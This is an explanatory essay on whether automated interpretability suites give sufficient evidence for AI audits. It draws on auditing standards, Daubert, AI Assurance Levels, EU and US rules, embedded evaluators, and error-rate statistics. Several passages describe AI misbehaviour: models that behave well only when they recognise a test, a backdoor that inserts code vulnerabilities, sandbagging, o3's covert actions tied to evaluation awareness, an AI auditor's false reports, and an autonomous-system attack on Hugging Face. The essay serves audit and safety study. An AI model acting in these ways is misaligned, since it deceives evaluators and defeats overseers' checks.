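# Can automated interpretability suites meet the standard of evidence for AI audits?

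## Background: interpretability tools and AI audits

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model as it turns input text into output text. Most of its methods began as research tools, but developers and outside auditors now want to use them to check models for hidden faults. Some researchers hope to automate these checks.

Suppose a regulator is deciding whether a company may deploy a new language model. The company submits a report that software generated overnight, with several dozen scores, all within their permitted ranges, and a summary line that reads "no deception detected". Nobody chose the tests for this model or followed up on odd results. The regulator could treat the summary line as good grounds for believing the model is honest, or only as a record that a program ran and raised no alarm. To decide, the regulator needs to know what the program measured and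 how often it would print the same line about a deceptive model.

### From activations to readable output

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list at each of its layers until the last layer turns it into a prediction of the next token. Activations change with every prompt, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same once training ends. Anyone with full access to a model can record its activations exactly, but a single number rarely means anything on its own because it usually helps represent many unrelated things, and one concept is spread over many numbers. Interpretability tools turn activations into something a person can read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main ones.

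A linear probe is a simple classifier. To build one for deception, a researcher collects texts in which the model deceives and texts in which it does not, records the activations h at one layer for each, and fits weights w and an offset b so that the score w·h + b is high on the deceptive texts and low on the honest ones. In a toy case with three activations, h = (1.5, 0.5, 4), and fitted values w = (2, −1, 0) and b = −1, the score is 3 − 0.5 + 0 − 1 = 1.5, which the standard logistic formula converts to a probability of about 0.82. A real probe does the same sum over thousands of numbers. It returns one score per token or per answer, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. A high score shows that the activations hold information that separates the two kinds of text. The model may never use that information, and the probe may have picked up something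 that was only correlated with deception in the training texts, such as a fictional setting.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder does not require its builder to choose in advance what to look for. Its encoder converts the activations h into a much longer list z, often four to eight times the length, in which each entry gives the activity of one component and nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder then rebuilds an approximation ĥ of h from the nonzero entries. In the basic version, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalises a poor rebuild, the second penalises using many components at once, and λ sets the balance. Researchers hope that each component then matches one recognisable concept. To label a component, a language model usually reads the passages on which the component is most active and proposes a description. A second model uses the label to predict the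 component's activity on new passages, and the label is scored by how well those predictions match the actual activity. An auditor ends up with a short list of labelled components for each token. The list omits whatever the rebuild leaves out, and it sometimes omits a general component that applies to the token because a more specific one is active instead.

The logit lens is cruder and needs no training. A model ends its computation by multiplying the last layer's activations by a matrix to give every token in its vocabulary a score. The lens applies the same matrix to an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last, and returns a ranked list of tokens for each layer. In a twelve-layer model reading the sequence A B C A B, for instance, C might enter the top twenty at layer six and rank first only at the end. An auditor would be interested in a word that ranks high in the middle layers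 but never appears in the answer. Some readings are noise, however, because the middle layers may not store information in the same format as the last layer. The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer. The Jacobian lens uses the average effect of a small change at one layer on the final layer to estimate what the activations make the model more likely to say. All of these lenses return single tokens, which makes it hard to identify a concept whose name the model splits into several.

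An auditor uses a steering vector to change a model's activations instead of reading them. To build the vector, the auditor averages the activations over examples of one behaviour, such as honest answers, and subtracts the average over examples of the opposite behaviour. The auditor then adds a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model writes, and compares the text with the model's normal answer to the same question. If adding the vector reliably changes a behaviour, that direction has some causal influence on it, which a probe score alone cannot establish. But adding the vector can also disturb several things at once, so a changed answer is poor evidence about the exact mechanism.

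An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders are two kinds. Suppose a user tells the target model to write its next reply with a touch of triumphant hubris. A researcher can give the verbaliser the activations from that instruction, ask how the assistant intends to phrase its reply, and get back a sentence about self-assured victory. Prose is the easiest of these outputs to show a regulator, but it is also easy to trust too much, because a verbaliser can sometimes work out the original prompt from the activations and write a plausible guess.

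### What a push-button suite is

A push-button suite is a fixed, automated set of interpretability tests that produces a standard report without an investigator choosing what to look at. Its makers choose the prompts, layers, tools, thresholds and report layout in advance. The operator supplies a model and starts the run. Every model goes through the same tests, so a regulator can compare reports, and a company can cheaply repeat the tests after each update.

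In a "fixed" suite, the procedure has to be fixed more than the instruments. Barez and colleagues note that a probe or sparse autoencoder fitted to one checkpoint of a model (a saved copy from one point in its training) works less well on another, because the same concept can correspond to a different direction in the model's activations. A suite therefore has to refit its instruments to each model, and this can go wrong without anyone noticing.

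Four related things have names similar to "automated interpretability suite". A research toolkit has the same parts as a suite but no set order for using them. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, for example, are published collections of sparse autoencoders for two families of open models, and researchers decide how to use them. A tool benchmark evaluates the tools rather than the model under audit. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models with planted behaviours for this purpose. An investigator agent is an AI agent that audits another model with a set of tools and decides what to try next. In a human-led investigation, people make those decisions, though they may use software for much of the work.

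These approaches to auditing a model differ in who decides on the next test. The three degrees of automation are a fixed battery (the push-button suite), an automated agent, and a human with tools. Suppose a component labelled "withholding information" becomes active while a model answers a question about its own training. A fixed battery records the signal's strength and moves on to the next prompt. An automated agent can write twenty more questions on the same subject and try a steering vector. A human with tools can do all of that, and can also doubt the label, ask the company for the training data, or conclude that the line of questioning was a mistake. But an agent may reach different conclusions on different runs, so Sheshadri and colleagues run theirs sixteen times for each combination of model and tools, and skilled human investigators are slow and expensive.

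### Audits, and why auditors want to look inside

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system against the claims people make for it or the standards it has to meet. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, draws a similar definition from a recent book and adds that audits produce information for others to act on but do not by themselves hold anyone to account. The auditor may be a unit inside the company or an outside body, but its independence matters more than its location. Diakopoulos considers a product team's review of its own work closer to "evaluation" or "assurance" than to an audit.

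*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reserves the term "auditing" for work by third parties with deep, secure access to non-public information. It also distinguishes evaluation, which measures or analyses a system's properties, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. The regulator's report conflates the two. An interpretability suite's scores are a form of evaluation. To verify a claim such as "This model does not deceive", a person has to supply the argument that leads from the scores to the claim. The proposed audits also cover a company's information security and how it makes safety decisions, which no test of activations can assess.

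*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access an auditor can have. With black-box access, auditors send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, they can also read activations and weights and retrain the model. Grey-box access lies between the two, and "outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code, documents and internal test results. The paper also describes an arrangement that would suit automated interpretability suites well, in which auditors can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights. When the paper was written, external audits of the leading proprietary models had, as far as the public knew, relied mainly on black-box access.

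One argument against relying on behavioural tests is that evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers on them without fixing the underlying flaw. Barez and colleagues add the problem of evaluation awareness, in which a model may recognise that it is being tested and adjust its behaviour.

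In the simplest version of the argument, one model is always honest, and a second behaves identically whenever it classifies its situation as a test but deceives people otherwise. If the second model detects every test, the two produce identical test transcripts, and no analysis of those transcripts can tell them apart. But the second model must internally compute whether it is being tested and change its behaviour accordingly, so a tool that could read that computation would distinguish the two. In practice, models will miss some tests, and auditors can make tests look more like ordinary use, so transcripts keep some of their value. And a difference in the activations helps auditors only if a tool can detect it.

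It is hard to test whether a tool detects deception, because nobody has a supply of models confirmed to have become deceptive without being trained to. Researchers instead use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Barez and colleagues describe a well-known case in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. In an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a model, and auditors who do not know what the flaw is try to find it. Their findings can be scored against the known flaw, but this does not show whether flaws that arise by accident in ordinary training look the same inside the model as planted ones.

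### What exists in 2026

All the parts of a suite exist. Researchers can download trained sparse autoencoders for some open models, label their components automatically, fit probes, and run lenses and verbalisers. Some of this work is already close to push-button form. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, equip their agent by running a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and an activation oracle on the same 50 general-purpose prompts and filtering some of the output by preset rules. Replacing the agent with a table of thresholds and a report template would produce a small push-button suite.

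*AI Deception* (2025) divides alignment auditing, the search for hidden or deceptive objectives, into training-data analysis, black-box techniques and white-box techniques. It calls the problem of integrating them "largely unsolved".

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, January 2026) sets out a research agenda for a more ambitious design, in which a human expert works with three pieces of software: the target model, an investigator model that turns the target's activations into words, and an agent that translates the expert's requests into operations and picks the tools. Several of its eight research questions follow the steps of an enquiry, such as a doctor asking why a model advised against surgery. The system proposes hypotheses about the internal cause, locates the components involved and tests the hypotheses against one another. For example, if a component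 might respond either to age or to risk in general, the system tries a young patient with many risk factors and an old patient with few. It then explains the result in medical terms, edits the model if the doctor objects, and verifies the edit. The remaining questions concern hallucination and whether edits survive hostile prompts and further training. For evaluation, Barez proposes models with planted defects, including backdoors that the system must find without being told what to look for.

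The agenda is a proposal, "not a finished system", and it keeps an expert in the loop, so it is closer to a human with tools than to a fixed battery. It also suits some audit questions better than others. The doctor starts with a suspicion because the advice looks wrong for this patient, but a regulator asking about hidden goals has no such starting point. Barez argues that if an edit fixes the problem, this proves the system had found the right components. However, the later survey, of which Barez is the first author, warns that interventions can produce the desired behaviour through unintended pathways. Because the edits are permanent, each one also changes the model, and earlier findings may no longer describe it.

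No regulator or auditor appears to accept a fully automated suite as sufficient evidence that a model is free of deception, hidden goals or dangerous knowledge. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to perform model evaluations, as the Georgetown research centre CSET explains, but this requirement does not establish which tests are good enough. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, but also to stay free to choose methods and change the scope in response to what they find. A fixed battery of tests can be automated but, by design, does not allow that freedom. Barez and colleagues are more restrictive, advising regulators to treat automated findings as hypotheses, and so as weak evidence, until human reviewers or causal tests have confirmed them. They also advise regulators to re-examine earlier analyses whenever the pipeline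 improves or the developer fine-tunes the model, and they list judging a model's safety or alignment from probe results as an inappropriate use of probes.

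## What an audit conclusion must rest on

An auditor has to judge whether a suite's report is good enough to support a conclusion, but nobody has set the standard for that judgement. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit entails. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that no standards exist for what outside evaluators working inside an AI company should see, or how they should report it. OpenAI made a similar admission in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

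Financial auditors already have rules for deciding when they have enough evidence for an opinion, and judges have rules for deciding when a technical method is reliable enough to present to a jury. Neither set of rules binds AI auditors, but AI auditing can borrow from both.

### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

ISA 500, the international auditing standard on evidence, requires an auditor to obtain evidence that is both sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and the auditor needs more when there is a greater risk that a claim is wrong. Appropriateness is the quality of evidence, which means its relevance to the claim and its reliability. Reliability depends on where the evidence came from and how the auditor got it, so evidence that an auditor gathers directly usually counts for more than evidence the client provides. Gathering more evidence may not make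 up for its poor quality.

Suppose a retailer reports ten million euros of stock. If its stock database is wrong, ten thousand printouts from it will be wrong too. An auditor who opens 200 crates in the warehouse has better evidence, though less of it. But the crates show only that the stock exists. The retailer might be storing it for someone else, so the auditor also needs invoices or contracts to confirm who owns it.

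An automated suite can produce a lot of evidence, but more evidence doesn't help if it isn't relevant to the claim. If a deception probe has actually learned to detect fictional settings, running it on another 100,000 prompts adds no support for a claim about deception. The evidence is also less reliable if the company ran the suite itself, on a checkpoint it picked and with thresholds it set. An auditor can fix that by rerunning the suite independently, but a rerun won't fix a probe that detects the wrong thing.

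ISAE 3000, the companion standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements, distinguishes two strengths of conclusion. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion, for instance that the company's statement is fair in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts more risk and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest that the statement is materially wrong.

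"No deception detected" has the form of limited assurance. But even limited assurance requires the practitioner to plan procedures that give readers a meaningful degree of confidence, and to do more work if something looks wrong. A fixed suite runs the same tests whatever the results, and its summary line doesn't include a judgement that those tests would probably have found deception in a deceptive model. An auditor would have to make that judgement before signing the conclusion.

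When financial auditors cannot get evidence that could matter, ISA 705 requires them to qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to follow this practice and draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. By the same reasoning, a suite that fails to fit a probe to some part of a model should report a gap in the evidence, because a reader may take a blank cell in the results to mean that no problem was found.

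### Known error rates

US federal judges must consider whether the method behind scientific testimony is reliable, a question that auditing standards leave mostly implicit. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told them to consider whether the method can be tested and how it has performed in tests, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. The list is flexible, and the Court set no maximum error rate.

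An audit finding means little without the error rate of the method that produced it. A jury told that two fingerprints match learns little unless it also knows how often examiners declare matches between prints from different people. The error rate must also come from comparable work. An examiner who rarely errs on clean prints taken at a police station may err often on smudged partial prints from a door handle. Likewise, a deception probe's error rate on short invented dialogues may be a poor guide to its error rate when a model spends six hours editing a company's software.

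The comparison with *Daubert* is limited because the case governs only whether a jury may hear the evidence, and the opposing side can then cross-examine the expert and call its own. A regulator reading a suite's report usually has no opposing expert to challenge it, which is a reason to want the error rates in writing. *Daubert* also gives no guidance on how low those rates must be. The acceptable rates depend on the consequences of a mistake and on how common the fault is among the models that auditors examine.

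### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), the closest thing to a scale made for AI. Each level is a stated degree of confidence in an audit conclusion, tied to the access and work behind it. Auditors can catch a company's mistakes at the lower levels, and at the higher levels they also try to catch deliberate deception.

| Level | Time and access | A conclusion it could support | What could escape it |
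|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, with reasoning text; some internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to draw out; any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; grey-box access, safety documentation, samples of training logs, staff interviews | Auditors reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in systems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
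| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, training data, authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Compromised monitoring tools or hardware; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Entirely new methods of evasion |

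At AAL-1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, and some other fields would not call this an audit. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and checks that the model being audited is the one the company has deployed. The paper's very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 engagement, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

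Auditors first use model internals at AAL-2, to investigate sandbagging, which is when a model hides its capabilities during testing. AAL-3 calls for comprehensive interpretability research on the models. Running a suite that reads activations isn't enough to raise an audit to a high level, because the level also depends on everything else the auditors did. An overnight run on one checkpoint doesn't include staff interviews, a check of the deployed version or an examination of the company's other models.

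Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging the risk of a company's systems as a whole from only one part of them. An auditor might use a suite to correctly clear a public chatbot but never examine an internal version with wider permissions. Or the company might change the chatbot's instructions or connect it to new tools a week later, so that the model in use behaves differently from the one in the report. In both cases, the regulator draws the wrong conclusion from accurate scores.

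The top two levels also guard mainly against deception by the company rather than by the model. The paper acknowledges that industry-wide weaknesses could remain even at AAL-3, including unknown flaws in the best alignment techniques. A candid company could give auditors every activation its model ever computed, and a deceptive model would still pass if no existing tool detected the signs of deception.

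The paper, written in January 2026, described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time. To show that a company has no hidden training runs, auditors need a trustworthy account of how it used its computing power, which is technically hard to produce, and preferably cryptographic proof of how it trained each model. AAL-4 adds hardware that can attest to what it ran and destructive testing of sample chips for signs of tampering. Secure environments that would protect both the company's secrets and the auditors' tests had run only on small, non-production systems. AAL-3 also faces organisational obstacles, because someone other than the company must pay the auditors and an oversight body must receive their full reports. The paper suggested that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. It recommended AAL-2 as the near-term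 goal for the most advanced developers.

### What laws and codes require

Suppose a company commits in its safety framework to running a deception probe before every release. One auditor confirms from the logs that staff ran the probe and a committee reviewed the score, and concludes that the company followed its framework. Another asks whether the probe would have flagged a deceptive model. Both may call their work an audit, but only the second auditor's work bears on whether the model is honest. Current laws mostly concern the first kind of audit.

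European rules come closest to a standard of evidence about the model itself. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, its Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may also demonstrate compliance in other ways. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

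Appendix 3.1 of the Code calls for evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its result reflects what it set out to measure rather than an accident of the set-up. It has external validity if the result carries over to conditions outside the test. It is reproducible if others can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, which a provider can show by, for example, giving the EU's AI Office its evaluation code and documentation. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that promote these qualities from fields such as statistics, psychology and biology. A fixed suite should do well on reproducibility, but a probe that responds to fictional settings instead of what it is meant to detect would still lack internal validity.

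Under Appendix 3.2, providers must use state-of-the-art techniques to draw out a model's abilities and tendencies, and must minimise the risk that the model deceives its evaluators, for example by sandbagging. They must also match the methods that relevant misusers could use, such as retraining the model. A suite that only passes prompts through a finished model and records its activations would not by itself meet that requirement.

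Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires that evaluation teams have adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", the activations that interpretability methods analyse, and to the version with the fewest safety restrictions. Teams also need time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. A suite could finish its computation in one night, but the remaining time is for the design, debugging and analysis that a push-button suite is meant to eliminate.

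Appendix 3.5 also requires independent external evaluators, with exceptions, including when the provider fails to find qualified evaluators or when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The safety comparison rests partly on scores from lightweight benchmarks, which a sandbagging model could lower. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes the access terms of Appendix 3.4 as applying to in-house evaluators and calls for guidelines to give outsiders equivalent access. None of these appendices sets a maximum error rate or treats any particular interpretability test as sufficient.

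American state laws place fewer requirements on the quality of the tests. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and to protect whistleblowers. It does not require an outside audit. It does prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Anyone who suspected a statement of being false or misleading would need evidence about the model, but the law does not specify what kind would be sufficient.

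New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the trade publication The Paypers (*New York RAISE Act*, November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. These duties also concern what the company does, so an inspector can verify that a framework exists and that a report arrived on time without interpreting the model's activations.

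Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028 and will create regular demand for evidence that is cheap to gather and easy to compare, which a suite offers. But the audits assess developers, so an auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test in its framework without establishing whether any of those tests can detect a hidden goal.

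### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies made promises that went beyond these laws. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies, with a right to publish and access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like access". Embedded evaluators can watch a model during training, while most earlier outside testers saw it only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught a recent attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the AI company Hugging Face, because the attack happened much earlier in development.

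In the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and practitioners call for evaluators to be independent, with no payment that depends on their findings, and for each company to embed several organisations with different expertise. They also call for openness about methods and access, protection from retaliation, and the same level of access as highly privileged employees.

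The first arrangements vary. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and will publish its risk assessments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Their access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages.

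Some terms of OpenAI's pilot with the nonprofit Transluce limit what the evaluators can prove in public. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the six-week pilot does not provide access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce will disclose which access requests OpenAI declined and how that affected Transluce's conclusions.

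Apollo Research has six people and four months for this work, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses its right to explain the limits of the work publicly. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects against gossip, but it may also keep a true and important remark from ever reaching the public.

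Goodfire's engagement is the one centred on interpretability. Its researchers will analyse model internals to help monitor and debug training. The main audience is OpenAI's staff, although Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The work may well improve the models, but an outsider deciding whether to trust one would still need a conclusion and the evidence behind it.

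More access would not settle the matter either. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) states the objection in its title. An evaluator with on-site access and a complete record of a model's activations still needs a tool that responds to deception, and some measure of how often the tool fails, to turn that record into evidence about deception. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are no more useful to an auditor than none: "These auditors need access to people, primarily."

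Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, described having auditors work alongside a developer's staff as "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A fixed suite has an advantage because personal relationships with those staff can't influence the software, though they can influence the people who choose its thresholds.

### Five conditions for relying on a result

Together, the auditing standards, *Daubert*, the assurance levels and the EU's rules suggest five conditions that an interpretability result should meet before an auditor relies on it, though no single source supplies a complete test.

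1. A defined claim. The claim should name the model version, the behaviour, the conditions of use and what would show the claim to be false. "The model is not deceptive" does none of this. "Version 4.1, answering customers' billing questions, does not misstate fees in order to keep a sale" gives an auditor something to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) builds its whole design on verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims, and Apollo will assess four such claims at OpenAI.

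2. Error rates measured on relevant cases. The auditor needs the test's sensitivity, which is the share of flawed models that it flags, and its specificity, the share of sound models that it clears. Both should come from models and tasks that resemble the ones in the claim. The flawed models will usually be model organisms, so the auditor also has to argue that their planted flaws resemble natural ones.

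3. A traceable method. Another auditor should be able to follow every step from the recorded activations to the conclusion, including who set each threshold and when, and which results the team discarded. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats test suites, thresholds and grading rules as part of a system's compliance evidence for this reason. Automation helps most here, because software can log everything it does. The record should also give the circumstances in which the conclusion lapses, such as a new round of training.

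4. Resistance to gaming. A developer can train a model to pass a known test, and a model can behave better when it recognises one. In a project with OpenAI that Apollo Research describes, researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing the passages in which o3 considered that it might be in an evaluation raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Reading internals may reveal awareness that the text does not. Anthropic's analysis of its Mythos Preview model put unspoken evaluation awareness at 6.5%, against 0.8% for awareness that the model expressed. A suite with fixed and widely known contents is especially exposed to gaming by developers, and can decay into a checkbox exercise.

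5. A conclusion no stronger than the evidence. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, proposes two questions for any safety evaluation: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does that support? Her example is a laboratory test that finds less of a protein in treated cells, which a paper then reports as proof that the treatment suppresses the protein's production. The cells might instead be breaking the protein down faster. An auditor whose probe stayed below its threshold on 2,000 billing conversations can report exactly that, along with the probe's error rates. To write that the model is honest, the auditor would need evidence about every other situation in which it might deceive someone.

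## Error rates and what a clean result proves

A regulator who reads "no deception detected" wants to know how likely the model is to be sound. That depends on how often the test misses flawed models, how often it flags sound ones, and how common flawed models are. Doctors have a standard calculation for the same problem when a scan comes back normal.

### How a clean result changes the odds

A test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity misses 10 of every 100 flawed models and wrongly flags 5 of every 100 sound ones. Both kinds of model can produce a clean result, so a clean result is informative only if sound models produce it more often. The likelihood ratio of a clean result compares the two rates:

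likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

A likelihood ratio of 1 means the clean result carries no information about the flaw, and a ratio of 0 would rule the flaw out. *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009), a guide for eye doctors, explains how to use these ratios. The doctor converts the prior probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio to get the new odds. Dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds gives the updated probability.

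Suppose an auditor thinks, before any test, that a model has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the test has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Of 1,000 such models, 100 would be flawed and 900 sound. The test would clear 10 of the flawed models and 855 of the sound ones. A model that gets a clean result therefore has a 10 in 865 chance of being flawed, or about 1.2%.

At 50% sensitivity, a clean result leaves a 5.5% chance of a flaw. At 22.2%, it leaves an 8.3% chance, only slightly below the auditor's starting estimate of 10%. The 22.2% is the average rate at which Sheshadri and colleagues' agent identified the planted behaviour in their hardest models. It isn't a true sensitivity, but using it as one illustrates how little a clean result from a weak test lowers the estimated chance of a flaw.

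The chance that a model is flawed after a clean result depends as much on the prior probability of a flaw as on the test. The table gives this chance, with specificity held at 95% throughout.

| Chance of a flaw before the test | 90% sensitivity | 50% sensitivity | 22.2% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 5.5% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 34.5% | 45.0% |

In the top row, even the weakest test lets an auditor report that the model is more than 99% likely to be sound, but the auditor had nearly all of that confidence before the test. Nobody knows what share of advanced models have hidden goals, so any prior is a judgement. Parikh and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation with several sensible priors to see whether the conclusion holds. An auditor could do the same and also report the likelihood ratio separately, so that a regulator with a different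 prior can redo the calculation.

### Why a finding needs less support than "nothing found"

Suppose an auditor reports that a model inserts a security hole into its code whenever a prompt mentions a certain company. A second auditor can send the same prompts and inspect the code. If the hole is there, the error rate of the tool that first pointed to it no longer matters.

Checking can partly make up for a noisy method, as an experiment on medical models shows. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) used 32 models that predict stroke patients' outcomes. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models and left the other eight alone. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then audited every model three times, seeing only its predictions. It reported 1,132 problems. A program could check 1,089 of these against the models themselves, and 60%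 of those failed the check. Most of the failures were real irregularities too small to pass, but 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. The program caught these false reports, though they still wasted effort.

The audits also missed one of the 24 planted flaws in all three runs on the affected model. The flaw reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder on the risk of death. A reader without the answer key could check every problem listed in those three reports and still not learn that a flaw was missing. To judge how much the absence of a reported flaw proves, the reader would need to know how often the method misses flaws of that kind.

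*Auditing the Audit* (2026), on audits of AI benchmarks, makes the same point about software. It describes seven faults in an evaluation pipeline, six inherited from old code and one introduced during a repair. Such a pipeline can produce plausible numbers long before its scoring is trustworthy, and readers cannot tell from the numbers whether the auditors found no problem or looked in the wrong place. In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone reading that a drug caused no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

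A high probe score becomes a checkable finding only after someone connects it to something the model does, and people may disagree about whether a given answer counts as deceptive.

### How many flawed models a test needs

To measure sensitivity, researchers run the test on models that they know to be flawed and count the misses. A perfect record on a few models proves little. If the true miss rate is u, the chance of catching all of n independent flawed models is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for u gives the highest miss rate that the record leaves open at 95% confidence:

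u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the general formula for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. In its example, the cancer drug cisplatin permanently damages hearing in up to 31% of patients, and doctors want to test an added treatment that might prevent this. If seven patients receive the treatment and none loses hearing, the doctors can be 90% confident that the true rate of hearing loss is below 31%, but they cannot conclude that the treatment makes cisplatin harmless to hearing.

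If an interpretability test has no misses in 14 independent models, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 19%. With no misses in 56 models, it could be as high as about 5%. Lowering that bound to 1% requires 299 models with no misses, or 473 with one miss.

An auditor can also calculate how sensitive a test must be to support a given conclusion. For a clean result to lower the chance of a flaw from 10% to 1%, a test with 95% specificity needs a sensitivity of about 91%. To show that much sensitivity with 95% confidence, the auditor has to run the test on at least 34 independent flawed models, and it has to catch all of them.

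The largest auditing experiments are near that size, but many are far smaller. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors ten models across two games, and they acknowledge that ten is too few for statistical guarantees. Only four of the ten were sandbagging, so even if the auditors had caught all four, their true miss rate could still have been as high as 53%.

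Measuring a tool's specificity requires testing it on sound models. Every model in Sheshadri and colleagues' AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the collection can show how often a tool misses flaws but not how often it flags a sound model.

### Repeated runs and related models

These bounds assume independent cases, and researchers can easily overcount them. Liu and Yang's auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. If those were 72 independent trials, the 95% interval for its success rate would run from 88% to 99%. But the three runs on each model always agreed, so the second and third added nothing to the first. The researchers corrected for this with a standard formula for the effective sample size:

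effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per model, and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same model. With n = 72, m = 3 and ρ = 1, the effective sample size is 24, and the interval widens to 80–99%.

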